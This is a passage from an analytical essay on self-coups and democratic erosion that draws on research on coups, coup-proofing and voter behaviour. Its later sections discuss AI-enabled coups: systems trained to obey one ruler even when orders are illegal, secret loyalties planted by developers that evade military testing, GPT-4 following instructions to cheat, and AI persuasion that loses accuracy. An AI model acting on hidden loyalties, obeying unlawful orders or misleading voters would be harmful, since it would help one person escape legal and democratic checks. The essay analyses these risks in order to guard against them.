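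By Chin and Wright's figures, at most nine elected leaders have failed in a self-coup since 1945, and Serrano, Castillo and Yoon would make up a third of them. Self-coups therefore fail much less often than the four cases here suggest, and these cases are useful mainly for showing how a failure happens.

Chin and Wright think most attempts fail because military and party elites defect, often after large protests or foreign condemnation. Yoon was very unusual in acting without the support of his own party's leaders. They also expect long experience of democracy to help defeat attempts. These judgments rest on a small number of failures and don't fully explain why the elites defected. In Guatemala and South Korea, a court or legislature acted first and gave others a reason to abandon the president.

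### The selection problem

Chin and Wright explain the high success rate by arguing that leaders who expect to fail usually do not try. Zhu made the same argument about ordinary coups in an earlier draft, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. This selection makes it hard to tell from recorded attempts whether erosion helps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are four groups of 100 leaders, and each leader acts only if the chance of success is above one third.

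| Situation | Chance of success | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erosion, no army support | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| No erosion, army support | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Erosion, no army support | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Erosion, army support | 90% | 100 | 90 |

In this example erosion improves every leader's chances. Yet the recorded success rate is 80 percent without erosion and only 65 percent with it (130 of 200), because the leaders who act without erosion all have the army behind them. A researcher who compared only leaders with army support would correctly find that erosion helps, raising the success rate from 80 percent to 90. But the data would not show the much larger gain for leaders without army support, from 5 percent to 40, because none of them makes an attempt without erosion.

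Leaders sometimes attempt a seizure without prior erosion because they misjudge their chances. Castillo's attempt in Peru is the best example, and it failed at once. Some also act despite poor odds because they have little left to lose. Castillo could have lost office that same afternoon anyway, and Yoon, in South Korea, faced growing legal trouble over his wife. Such attempts may therefore fail partly because desperate leaders make them, often in a hurry.

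Leaders also do not choose freely between gradual erosion and sudden seizure, because weakening checks by law takes votes in the legislature, or a referendum. Orbán had the votes and used them for sixteen years, while all four presidents here faced a legislature they did not control. A lack of votes pushes a president toward a sudden seizure and also leaves in place the legislature, the body most likely to resist it.

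### Does erosion improve the odds?

Even apart from selection, the published success rates cannot show whether weakening the courts first helps a seizure succeed. Chin and Wright give one overall rate and Zhu gives rates by method, but neither separates leaders who had first weakened the courts from those who had not. Chin and Wright's definition also excludes seizures that a captured court approves, which are some of the most relevant cases. For example, they exclude Bolivia's president Evo Morales, who got around term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval, because the procedure was constitutional.

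Zhu's figures suggest that control of institutions affects whether these attempts succeed. All ten attempts to abolish term limits and all seven attempts by leaders to declare themselves president for life succeeded, while leaders who refused to accept election defeat almost always failed. Zhu concludes that success depends less on how flagrant the violation is than on how firmly the leader already controls the courts, the legislature and the security forces. But many of these leaders were already dictators, and the figures do not separate control of the courts from control of the army.

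A better test would need records of both failed and successful attacks on particular institutions, and of the resistance to each. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl, 2025) describes a dataset of this kind. A researcher would still have to measure army support before each attempted seizure, since it is easy to call an army disloyal after it has refused to support the attempt.

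The individual cases fit the view that erosion prepares the way for a final step, but only in the sense that it improves a ruler's chances. Fujimori's success shows that a ruler with the army and the public on his side can do without long erosion. The three failures show that working courts and legislatures can defeat an attempt within hours or days, at least when the army refuses to support it or hesitates.

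The vote in Seoul suggests that erosion would have had to produce a legislature loyal to Yoon personally. Winning more seats for his party would not have guaranteed this, since 18 of its 108 members voted against him that night. If the party had held a bare majority of 151 seats, the 149 opposition members would have needed only two defectors, provided they all reached the chamber.

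## Soldiers and officials who must obey, and what automation would change

No ruler can close a parliament alone. Yoon needed pilots, special forces and police in Seoul, and some of them stalled. In Guatemala, Serrano needed the electoral tribunal to organize a new vote, and it refused. But very few people can be enough to carry out a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions that 60 soldiers deposed a president of Dahomey in 1967 and that a 1981 coup in Ghana took only ten. Groups that small can succeed only if thousands of other soldiers do not resist.

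### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Some earlier writers treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and others as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

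A small model with invented numbers shows why an officer's own politics may matter little. Let w be what the officer gains by ending up on the winning side instead of the losing one, which may mean a career instead of prison. Let b be the satisfaction of siding with the government, which this officer prefers, and q the officer's estimate that the coup will succeed. Joining the coup is worth qw, and staying loyal is worth (1 − q)w + b. The officer therefore joins when

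q > 1/2 + b / (2w).

If w is ten times b, the threshold is 55 percent, so an officer who prefers the government will still desert it once the coup looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail.

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed described their choices this way, saying that their political beliefs mattered little compared with their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers. The theory also explains why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won, and why coups seldom involve much bloodshed, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. In Singh's data, coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. He argues that this is because generals are better able to convince others that the outcome is settled. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin,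 but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their own soldiers would obey.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the data begin only in 1950. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the conspirators' claims of wide support lost credibility once people knew he had survived. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion with sympathizers among the generals collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. Both examples fit the model if ideology affects q, each officer's guess about the others, as well as b.

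Another reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters controlled the messages going out (The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*). Controlling one broadcaster also matters less than it once did, since Turkey's plotters seized a television station in 2016 but Erdoğan still reached the public through a phone.

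Singh mainly studied attempts to remove a ruler. A ruler who attempts a self-coup starts with the advantages that Singh finds in senior generals, such as authority over the chain of command and easy access to the media. Most officers will expect the others to obey, which may help explain why more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed. The theory may also explain why a court ruling or a vote in parliament can matter even when judges and deputies have no soldiers. Everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it, so an officer who wants to refuse has more reason to expect that others will refuse too. Capturing a court before the final seizure of power removes one source of such signals.

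### How rulers protect themselves from their own armies

Officers attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Attempts then became much rarer in Syria and Iraq, which had been among the most coup-prone countries in the world. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, attributes this to five methods that both countries shared with Saudi Arabia:

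- giving the most sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler
- building a second army outside the regular chain of command
- running several security agencies that watch the military and one another
- encouraging professional expertise in the regular army
- spending enough money to sustain all this

The second army must be near the government's key buildings, and well armed and loyal enough to stop any unit that moves against them. It does not have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put large National Guard garrisons between that army and the capital. When Iraq sent its Republican Guard brigade to fight Iran in 1980, one unit went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

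However, loyal people are scarce, as Quinlivan's calculations show. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while a force keeping order during an internal conflict may need 20. Alawites, the religious minority to which Syria's president Hafez al-Assad belonged, made up 12 percent of the population, or 120 people in every 1,000. If 11.4 percent of them were men aged 20 to 39, conscripting all of those men would yield 13.7 men per 1,000 people in the country. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, which by the same method gives about one man for every 7,000 people. Both rulers therefore had to arm and monitor people outside their most trusted group.

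These measures also have drawbacks. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that counterbalancing, the use of other armed forces to offset the regular army, makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent. She also found that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) discusses her later book, which uses data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She argues that a new force breeds resentment among regular soldiers, and that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 escalated into civil war.

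The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, new militias and intelligence services raise the risk in the next year, while presidential guards and militarized police have no significant effect. The review notes that De Bruin cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing buys rulers time without removing the danger. Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that coup-proofing is more likely to contribute to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because leaders then hesitate to send their best-protected units away to fight.

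De Bruin studied how counterbalancing works by comparing sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. Rival forces made it harder for plotters to coordinate, but it mattered more that the rival forces' members had a reason to resist, since new rulers might disband them. Her work does not cover self-coups, but such a force should also be useful to a ruler who attempts one, because members whose jobs depend on him have good reason to help him stay.

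### Who had secured armed support before acting?

| Ruler | Preparation | What the armed forces or police did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, 1933 | party paramilitaries and control of Prussia's police | arrested and intimidated opponents |
| Fujimori, 1992 | chose the army commander | occupied Congress and the courts |
| Maduro, 2016–2017 | inherited a military with a stake in the regime | stayed with the government |
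| Ortega, 2018–2021 | loyal police and armed supporters | cleared the protests and arrested rivals |
| Yoon, 2024 | put former schoolmates in key posts | deployed, but some soldiers stalled |
| Saied, 2021 | no purge or parallel force | closed parliament |
| Serrano, 1993 | no comparable preparation | went along for a week, then removed him |
| Castillo, 2022 | no comparable preparation | refused |

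Four of the five rulers who had secured some armed support got what they wanted, compared with one of the three who had not. The sample is small, and Saied's case shows that generals may cooperate for their own reasons. The table leaves out Erdoğan, whose large purge of the army came only after the coup attempt, and Orbán, who never tested whether his forces would obey him.

Yoon's failure is the most relevant to automation because his loyal commanders still depended on hundreds of people below them. A president can replace a dozen generals in a year, but choosing every pilot, sergeant and clerk for loyalty is much harder.

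### What singular loyalty would remove

Rulers have always had to earn, buy or compel the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders they consider illegal. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence. A developer can train a system to obey one person and then run copies of it in every drone or government office, and those copies would not refuse illegal orders.

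A military could adopt robots capable of assisting a coup without anyone having planned one. In one scenario, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The president, as commander in chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but does not specify which comes first when the two conflict. How the robots would behave in a coup then depends partly on accidents of training, and a president might discover that they will obey an illegal order.

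For the argument to hold, AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots or drones would have to be able to fully replace soldiers. The armed forces would have to deploy these machines widely, though not everywhere, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. The machines would also have to follow one person's orders even when those orders broke the law. Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that the necessary capabilities were far beyond the AI of the time, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Robots matter less in civilian government, where a ruler could replace officials with software that obeys the ruler, even in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

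They also describe two dangers that do not require open loyalty to a ruler. Someone at an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty that the military's tests would not detect. A small group with exclusive access to much better hacking tools could take control of military machines that nobody had designed to be disloyal.

Automation could make a self-coup easier to coordinate. A ruler who sounds out officers beforehand risks exposure, and even a friendly officer may desert if others do. A ruler with access to an automated military system could instead test in private how it responds to unlawful orders. Copies of one system would also tend to respond alike. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing an order, about 300 would refuse, which could be enough to delay the operation and encourage others. If 1,000 identical machines had the same chance of refusing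 but all responded in the same way, there would be a 70 percent chance that none refused.

That also means well-designed machines could be a stronger check than soldiers, because in the other 30 percent of cases the entire force refuses at once, which human armies rarely do. The outcome would depend much more on decisions a few people make during training and procurement, long before any crisis.

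Automation would also change Quinlivan's arithmetic. A ruler whose trusted group could supply only one man for every 7,000 people would no longer have to arm outsiders, because the size of a loyal force would depend on money and factories rather than the number of trusted people. And if officers avoid bloodshed partly to spare their own soldiers, a commander of machines would have less reason to avoid it.

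### Do machines follow bad orders more readily than people?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared people and AI systems directly, though with a much milder kind of wrongdoing. In their main task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the numbers. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

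In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions they received. The researchers gave the same kinds of instructions to GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. They then repeated the comparison with a task in which agents declared income subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates at which agents obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible:

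| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

People and machines both almost always followed honest instructions. The difference in the die-roll task remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, so the wording did not cause it. Three other models also cheated in most cases when told to.

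Warnings reduced cheating, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll task under every other warning. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain a ruler the same way, because the ruler would be the user. Someone else would have to add the ban and keep the ruler from removing it.

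People who give orders to a machine also cheat more when the orders can be vague. When participants reported die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. About 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine exact rules, but only about 15 percent were when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Vague goals let people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. An official who would never order the arrest of particular critics might likewise be willing to tell a system to reduce unrest.

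These experiments cannot show how often soldiers or officials would obey an order to close a parliament. The human agents were strangers on the internet who risked a small bonus by refusing. Soldiers have trained to obey and may face a court-martial for refusing, which could make them much more compliant, though an order to shoot at fellow citizens could make them less so. Köbis and colleagues also note that their tasks left out social factors such as collusion, whereas in a coup each officer watches what the others do. The models tested are now old, and a system that cheats over a few cents may still refuse to help with violence. The results do show that developers cannot assume a machine will refuse where many people would.

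### Rules for military AI

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. How well this would work depends on who decides what the law is. In Seoul, the constitution clearly let the Assembly end martial law, so a law-following machine would have had good grounds to let the deputies through. In Venezuela, the highest court told Maduro in Ruling 155 to take whatever military measures he thought necessary, and a machine that treated that court's rulings as law would have obeyed him. Law-following AI would therefore protect much better against a ruler who strikes while the courts are independent than against one who strikes after a long erosion of checks. Some human officers might still refuse an order that is lawful only because the ruler controls the judges.

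Davidson and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They ask what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and they warn that a commander could mislead it with false information or use another AI system to find a convincing loophole.

Another proposed rule would divide command so that no single person could direct enough machines to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or require approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. This works only if the officials are independent of one another, so command is not really divided if a president appoints everyone who must approve an order.

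They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty or security flaw cannot affect the entire force. Suppliers would not be truly independent if they all used the same company's AI to design their products, as several contractors could. Using several suppliers would also make it less likely that every machine responds to an unlawful order in the same way. But De Bruin's findings suggest that rival forces that respond differently may end up fighting each other.

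Developers could write such limits into the documents that guide a model's training, or into their contracts with governments. Davidson and colleagues like contracts because a government cannot change the terms alone. A developer can argue that it knows best where its system is unreliable, and that it should not supply the system for uses that could help someone seize power. A defense ministry can answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable, and that a weapon that might refuse a valid order endangers the troops who rely on it. Even people worried about coups have some reason to accept the ministry's argument, because Davidson and colleagues count the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt one. If the legislature set limits that both sides had to obey, neither would have the final say.

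### Would armies give up human command?

The main reason to doubt this is that armies are cautious. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, and they have little interest in machines that could replace them or be turned against them. According to Davidson and colleagues, military AI currently follows instructions while human operators remain responsible for obeying the law. The researchers expect armies to stay cautious but think that competition between states, or a war, could overcome this caution.

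It is hard to judge whether they are right about the speed. But slow automation protects less than it seems to, because a ruler would not need to automate the whole army. If officers join the side they expect to win, a modest force of reliable machines around the capital could persuade many human units to stand aside. Regular soldiers might, however, resent an automated guard as they have resented other new forces, and act before it was ready.

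Human command is also a weaker safeguard when fewer people are needed to use force. An army in which one officer can launch a thousand drones still has a human in command, but it no longer needs most of the people who could have refused the order. A more useful measure is how many people, chosen by different authorities, would have to cooperate to deploy a force large enough to hold the capital.

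## Voters who trade democratic rules for partisan gains

During the erosion stage, a ruler acts mostly through laws and appointments and seldom has to give soldiers an order they might refuse. Voters can punish these moves at the next election. In surveys, more than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, and people in other advanced democracies give similar answers. Yet voters re-elected Chávez, Erdoğan and Orbán after each had weakened the courts.

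### The price of defending a rule

In *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), the political scientist Milan Svolik argued that voters in a polarized electorate will give up democratic principles for partisan interests. They may dislike an undemocratic act and still vote for the politician responsible because they dislike the opponent's policies even more. This would explain why Haggard and Kaufman found polarization behind so many cases of backsliding.

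Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, turned the idea into a formula. A voter at position v on some policy scale values a candidate at position c at

−a(v − c)² − dM,

where a is how much the voter cares about policy, M is 1 if the candidate violates a democratic principle and 0 otherwise, and d is how much the voter dislikes the violation.

In an invented example, the policy scale runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, the policy weight a is 1, and the violation penalty d is 8. A voter at 6.5 is choosing between candidates at 4 and 6. The policy loss is 6.25 with the left candidate and 0.25 with the right candidate, so the voter prefers the right. If the right candidate violates a democratic principle, that loss rises to 8.25 and the voter switches to the left. If the candidates are instead at 2 and 8, the policy losses are 20.25 and 2.25. A violation then raises the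 right candidate's loss only to 10.25, so the voter stays with the right despite disliking the violation just as much.

The next table shows how many voters the right candidate loses in each situation. In the polarized electorate, 40 percent of voters are between 0 and 2, 40 percent are between 8 and 10, and the rest are spread evenly in between.

| Candidates' positions | Voters who switch | Share if voters are spread evenly | Share if voters are polarized |
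|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | those between 5 and 7 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 and 8 | those between 5 and 5.67 | 7% | 2% |

Suppose an incumbent gains 5 percent of the vote by closing polling stations in opposition areas. This violation then benefits the incumbent overall only when both the candidates and the voters are polarized.

### An experiment with invented candidates

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to test whether voters trade democratic rules for partisan gains. Each person chose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose age, profession, party and policies varied at random. In some choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as supporting fewer polling stations in the other party's areas or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party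 had appointed. The other candidate had done something harmless, such as serving on a scheduling committee. The descriptions avoided loaded words like "gerrymandering".

An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. But many of these contests were unrealistic, since they included races between two members of the same party and Democrats who stood to the right of Republicans. The penalty shrank as the researchers removed the unrealistic contests:

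| Contests included | Loss of vote share, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| And the candidates' policies differ | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| And the Republican is to the right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The last figure is the most realistic but also the least certain. The true penalty in such contests could be zero, or almost as large as in the whole experiment. If it is 3.5 points and those voters switch to the opponent, it changes the result only where the candidate would otherwise have won by less than about 7 points. In 2016, only 5.1 percent of US House districts were that close.

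Voters were much less likely to punish an undemocratic position when their own party's candidate took it. Only 13 percent of those who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate abandoned one who took such a position, compared with 34 percent of those who had been willing to vote for the other party's candidate. Republicans and Democrats were about equally biased. Most strong partisans still voted for their own party's candidate, and only independents who leaned toward a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat an undemocratic candidate.

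The penalty also depended on which democratic rule the candidate violated. It was largest for candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists (16.1 points) or ignore court rulings (14.1). Voters were more lenient toward rule by executive order when legislators won't cooperate (10.5), which is close to how German chancellors governed after 1930. They punished extramarital affairs and tax offenses more severely than any of these violations.

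### An assault in Montana

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The evening before Montana's May 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been questioning him about health care. The state's three largest newspapers withdrew their endorsements of him the next morning. But most Montanans vote by mail, and more than 90 percent of the mailed ballots had already arrived.

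The researchers compared how the Republican vote had changed since November 2016 among mail voters, who could not react to the assault, and among election-day voters, who could. In 87 precincts that counted the two groups separately, the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by 3.6 percentage points. They estimate a loss of about 8 points in an evenly divided precinct and none where Republicans had won three quarters of the vote in 2016. Gianforte won the election by 50 percent to 44.

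The pattern fits the theory, and these voters were making a real choice. But attacking a reporter is obviously a crime, and it changes no institution. Voters may simply have thought the attack made the candidate unfit for office, as Graham and Svolik acknowledge. They would probably react less strongly to a change in the rules for appointing judges.

### Other countries

Svolik has now run similar experiments in about 20 countries, he says in *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), a March interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast. In almost all of them, voters on average punished undemocratic behavior at least somewhat. Even people who value obedience over curiosity in children, a common measure of an authoritarian personality, punished it to some extent.

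In seven European countries, from Sweden to Serbia, supporters of far-right parties were the least willing to put democracy first. They cared no more intensely about their policies than left-wing voters did, but they cared less about democracy, including fair elections. In Venezuela just after Chávez's death, however, left-wing voters put their economic interests first. Svolik cautions that the left's leaders were also the ones behaving undemocratically at the time, so the opposition's voters were harder to test. Together, the results suggest that the tendency to put other interests ahead of democracy does not belong permanently to one side.

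The theory also implies that a ruler is most vulnerable to a challenger with similar policies. A month before Hungary's election, Svolik described Péter Magyar as such a challenger, a conservative who had left Fidesz and promised to be neither corrupt nor undemocratic. Magyar's victory fits the theory, although a weak economy and corruption scandals also helped him.

### Do voters know what they are trading?

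The use of invented candidates is a weakness of these experiments. Respondents lose nothing by choosing the more democratic candidate and may want to look principled, which would make the measured penalty too high. The penalty could also be too low, because respondents read about the violation only once, in a neutral line, whereas opponents and newspapers in a real campaign would repeat it for weeks. The Montana case avoids both problems, but it is only one election.

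Another objection is that voters may disagree about what is undemocratic. The podcast's host pointed out that many people think the other party is just as bad, so they believe they are defending democracy when they vote for their own. Svolik answers that people are good at justifying a choice they have already made. To check, he asks respondents to rate the same practices, described as happening in other countries, before they choose a candidate. Most recognize the practices as undemocratic, but some still vote for a candidate who proposes them. He concludes that a majority knowingly make the trade, but calls the exact proportions an open question.

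The check shows that voters understand the rules in the abstract, but it doesn't answer the host's point, because in the main experiment the undemocratic candidate's opponent had always done something harmless. Real voters often believe they are choosing between two offenders. After Texas Republicans redrew congressional districts in their own favor, Californians approved a plan to do the same for Democrats. Almost everyone tells pollsters they dislike gerrymandering, but many will accept it as retaliation. Svolik thinks both sides may eventually learn from retaliation that such moves don't benefit them. Retaliation also gives a ruler an excuse, since he or she can present any attack on a court as a response to something the opposition did.

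The finding that voters rarely reward violations comes from experiments on ordinary contests between two candidates, and it may not hold when a ruler attacks an institution that the public already despises. In Tunisia, even the poll least favorable to Saied found that about half the country approved when he suspended parliament.

### Why small steps are easier to forgive

In the experiments everyone sees the violation, but real voters may miss it. Probably few Venezuelans changed their vote over the 2004 rule that let a simple majority of legislators appoint judges, but in 2015 that rule allowed the outgoing legislature to fill the supreme court.

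Voters who notice every violation may still forgive each one. In the example above, with the candidates at 2 and 8, the voter at 6.5 prefers the right candidate's policies by 18 points. Three violations at once would subtract 24 points, and the voter would switch. If the right candidate commits one violation before each of three elections, each subtracts 8 points and the voter stays every time. This assumes that voters treat earlier violations as settled. If a challenger credibly promises to reverse them all, as Magyar did, they all count in a single election.

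Gradual erosion can succeed even if voters care about democracy only as a way to get better governments. In a model by Luo and Przeworski (2023), which Grillo and colleagues summarize, an incumbent can tilt each election a little further in his own favor. If the challenger is worse, voters must choose between better policies now and the ability to replace the incumbent later. When the incumbent is fairly popular, they choose the policies every time, until they can hardly remove him. An unpopular incumbent also tilts elections, because he can't stay in office otherwise, but voters then turn against him.

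An open seizure of power lacks these advantages. It does all the harm to democracy at once and takes away the next election, so voters can no longer put off a decision until then. But the experiments provide little evidence about how voters would react to a seizure, because Graham and Svolik deliberately tested incremental violations rather than signs of a sharp turn toward dictatorship.

### How persuasive is conversational AI?

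In the formula, a ruler can keep a voter's support by making the opponent's policies seem worse or the violation of democratic rules seem less serious. Both require persuasion, and AI systems can now persuade people in conversation.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters around real elections. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated the candidates and then talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The chatbot shifted preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, a small effect but more than campaign advertisements usually achieve, according to Scientific American. It worked better on people who had opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed. The effects were larger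 in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the paper.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes conversational AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The best model moved opinions by almost 12 points out of 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages by the same model.

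Ten times more computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points. The most effective instruction was to give the user many facts and pieces of evidence. Personal data about the user added surprisingly little, less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they also found no clear benefit from interaction.

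### Persuasion against accuracy

Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate, but several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the table, a "reward model" is a second AI system that picks, from at least 12 replies, the one it predicts will change the user's mind most.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
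| Adding a reward model to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | no clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Systems probably get more claims wrong simply because they make many of them quickly. Developers could perhaps make persuasive systems more truthful without making them less persuasive, but a ruler who wanted persuasion would have little reason to insist on accuracy. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" (AIhub's *AI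 chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026)).

Listeners are also poor at detecting errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that how much people felt a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the speaker's claims were false. In their main experiments, which compared AI with human experts, newer models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters'.

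In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A ruler who relied on such conversations would have to repeat them or hold them shortly before a vote.

### If one side had the better system

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that having the only AI persuasion system matters more than having the best one. With a reward model, a small open model that can run on a laptop moved opinions by about 9 points, while the best model they tested moved them by almost 12. If arguments from both sides roughly cancel out, which these experiments did not test, the side with the better model would have a net advantage of about 3 points. If its opponents could not reach voters at all, it would keep the full 12. A government might therefore gain more by blocking the opposition's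 access to messaging platforms than by buying a stronger model.

Equal access would not remove every danger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models produce arguments for. But cheap persuasion could also help poorly funded opposition groups.

These figures measure changes in opinion, not votes, and a campaign has to reach people first. Suppose a conversation changes the votes of 3 in every 100 participants. A party that reaches a tenth of the electorate then moves 0.3 percent of the votes, which changes the margin by 0.6 points. Turkey's 2017 referendum passed by about three points, so reversing it would have taken conversations with half of voters. At these rates, AI could decide a very close vote but could not keep in power a ruler as unpopular as Orbán was in 2026.

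Real campaigns could do better or worse than this. The participants were volunteers in paid studies, and many people would ignore a political chatbot or leave after one message. Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. But a campaign can contact the same person many times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to exchange text messages with voters, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports are evidence that the method is in use, but they don't measure how many votes it changes. To measure that, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its system contacts, then compare how they vote with how the other voters do.

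## Fixed terms and waiting periods as a limit on speed

Even a ruler who keeps winning elections may have to wait years to fill a court or rewrite a constitution, because the law fixes when these things can happen. More staff or better software may help a government draft bills faster, but they do not make a judge's term end sooner.

With staggered terms, seats on a court or in a senate fall vacant a few at a time, so a party cannot win or fill them all through one election. Fixed election dates give voters a chance to remove a government before it has finished weakening the checks on its power. Some constitutions require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, which normally puts an election between the two votes. Notice periods require a government to publish a proposal some time before parliament votes, so that opponents can read it and organize.

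### A court with nine seats

Suppose a court has nine judges who serve 18-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A new government has no allies on the court, and the first vacancy comes two years after it takes office. It gains a majority after 10 years, when it appoints its fifth judge. If elections take place every four years, it has to win two more before then. With a 60 percent chance of winning each one, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting that long.

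A government that starts with *a* allies on the court needs 5 − *a* appointments, which take 2(5 − *a*) years. With two allies it waits six years and has to win only one more election. Deaths and resignations can shorten the wait further.

The government could also enlarge the court. To gain a majority at once, it would have to add 10 − 2*a* seats, which is ten if it has no allies on the court and six if it has two. Each ordinary appointment therefore reduces the number of new seats it needs by two, so a government that waits a few years can pack the court much less conspicuously.

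### Poland, 2015 to 2023

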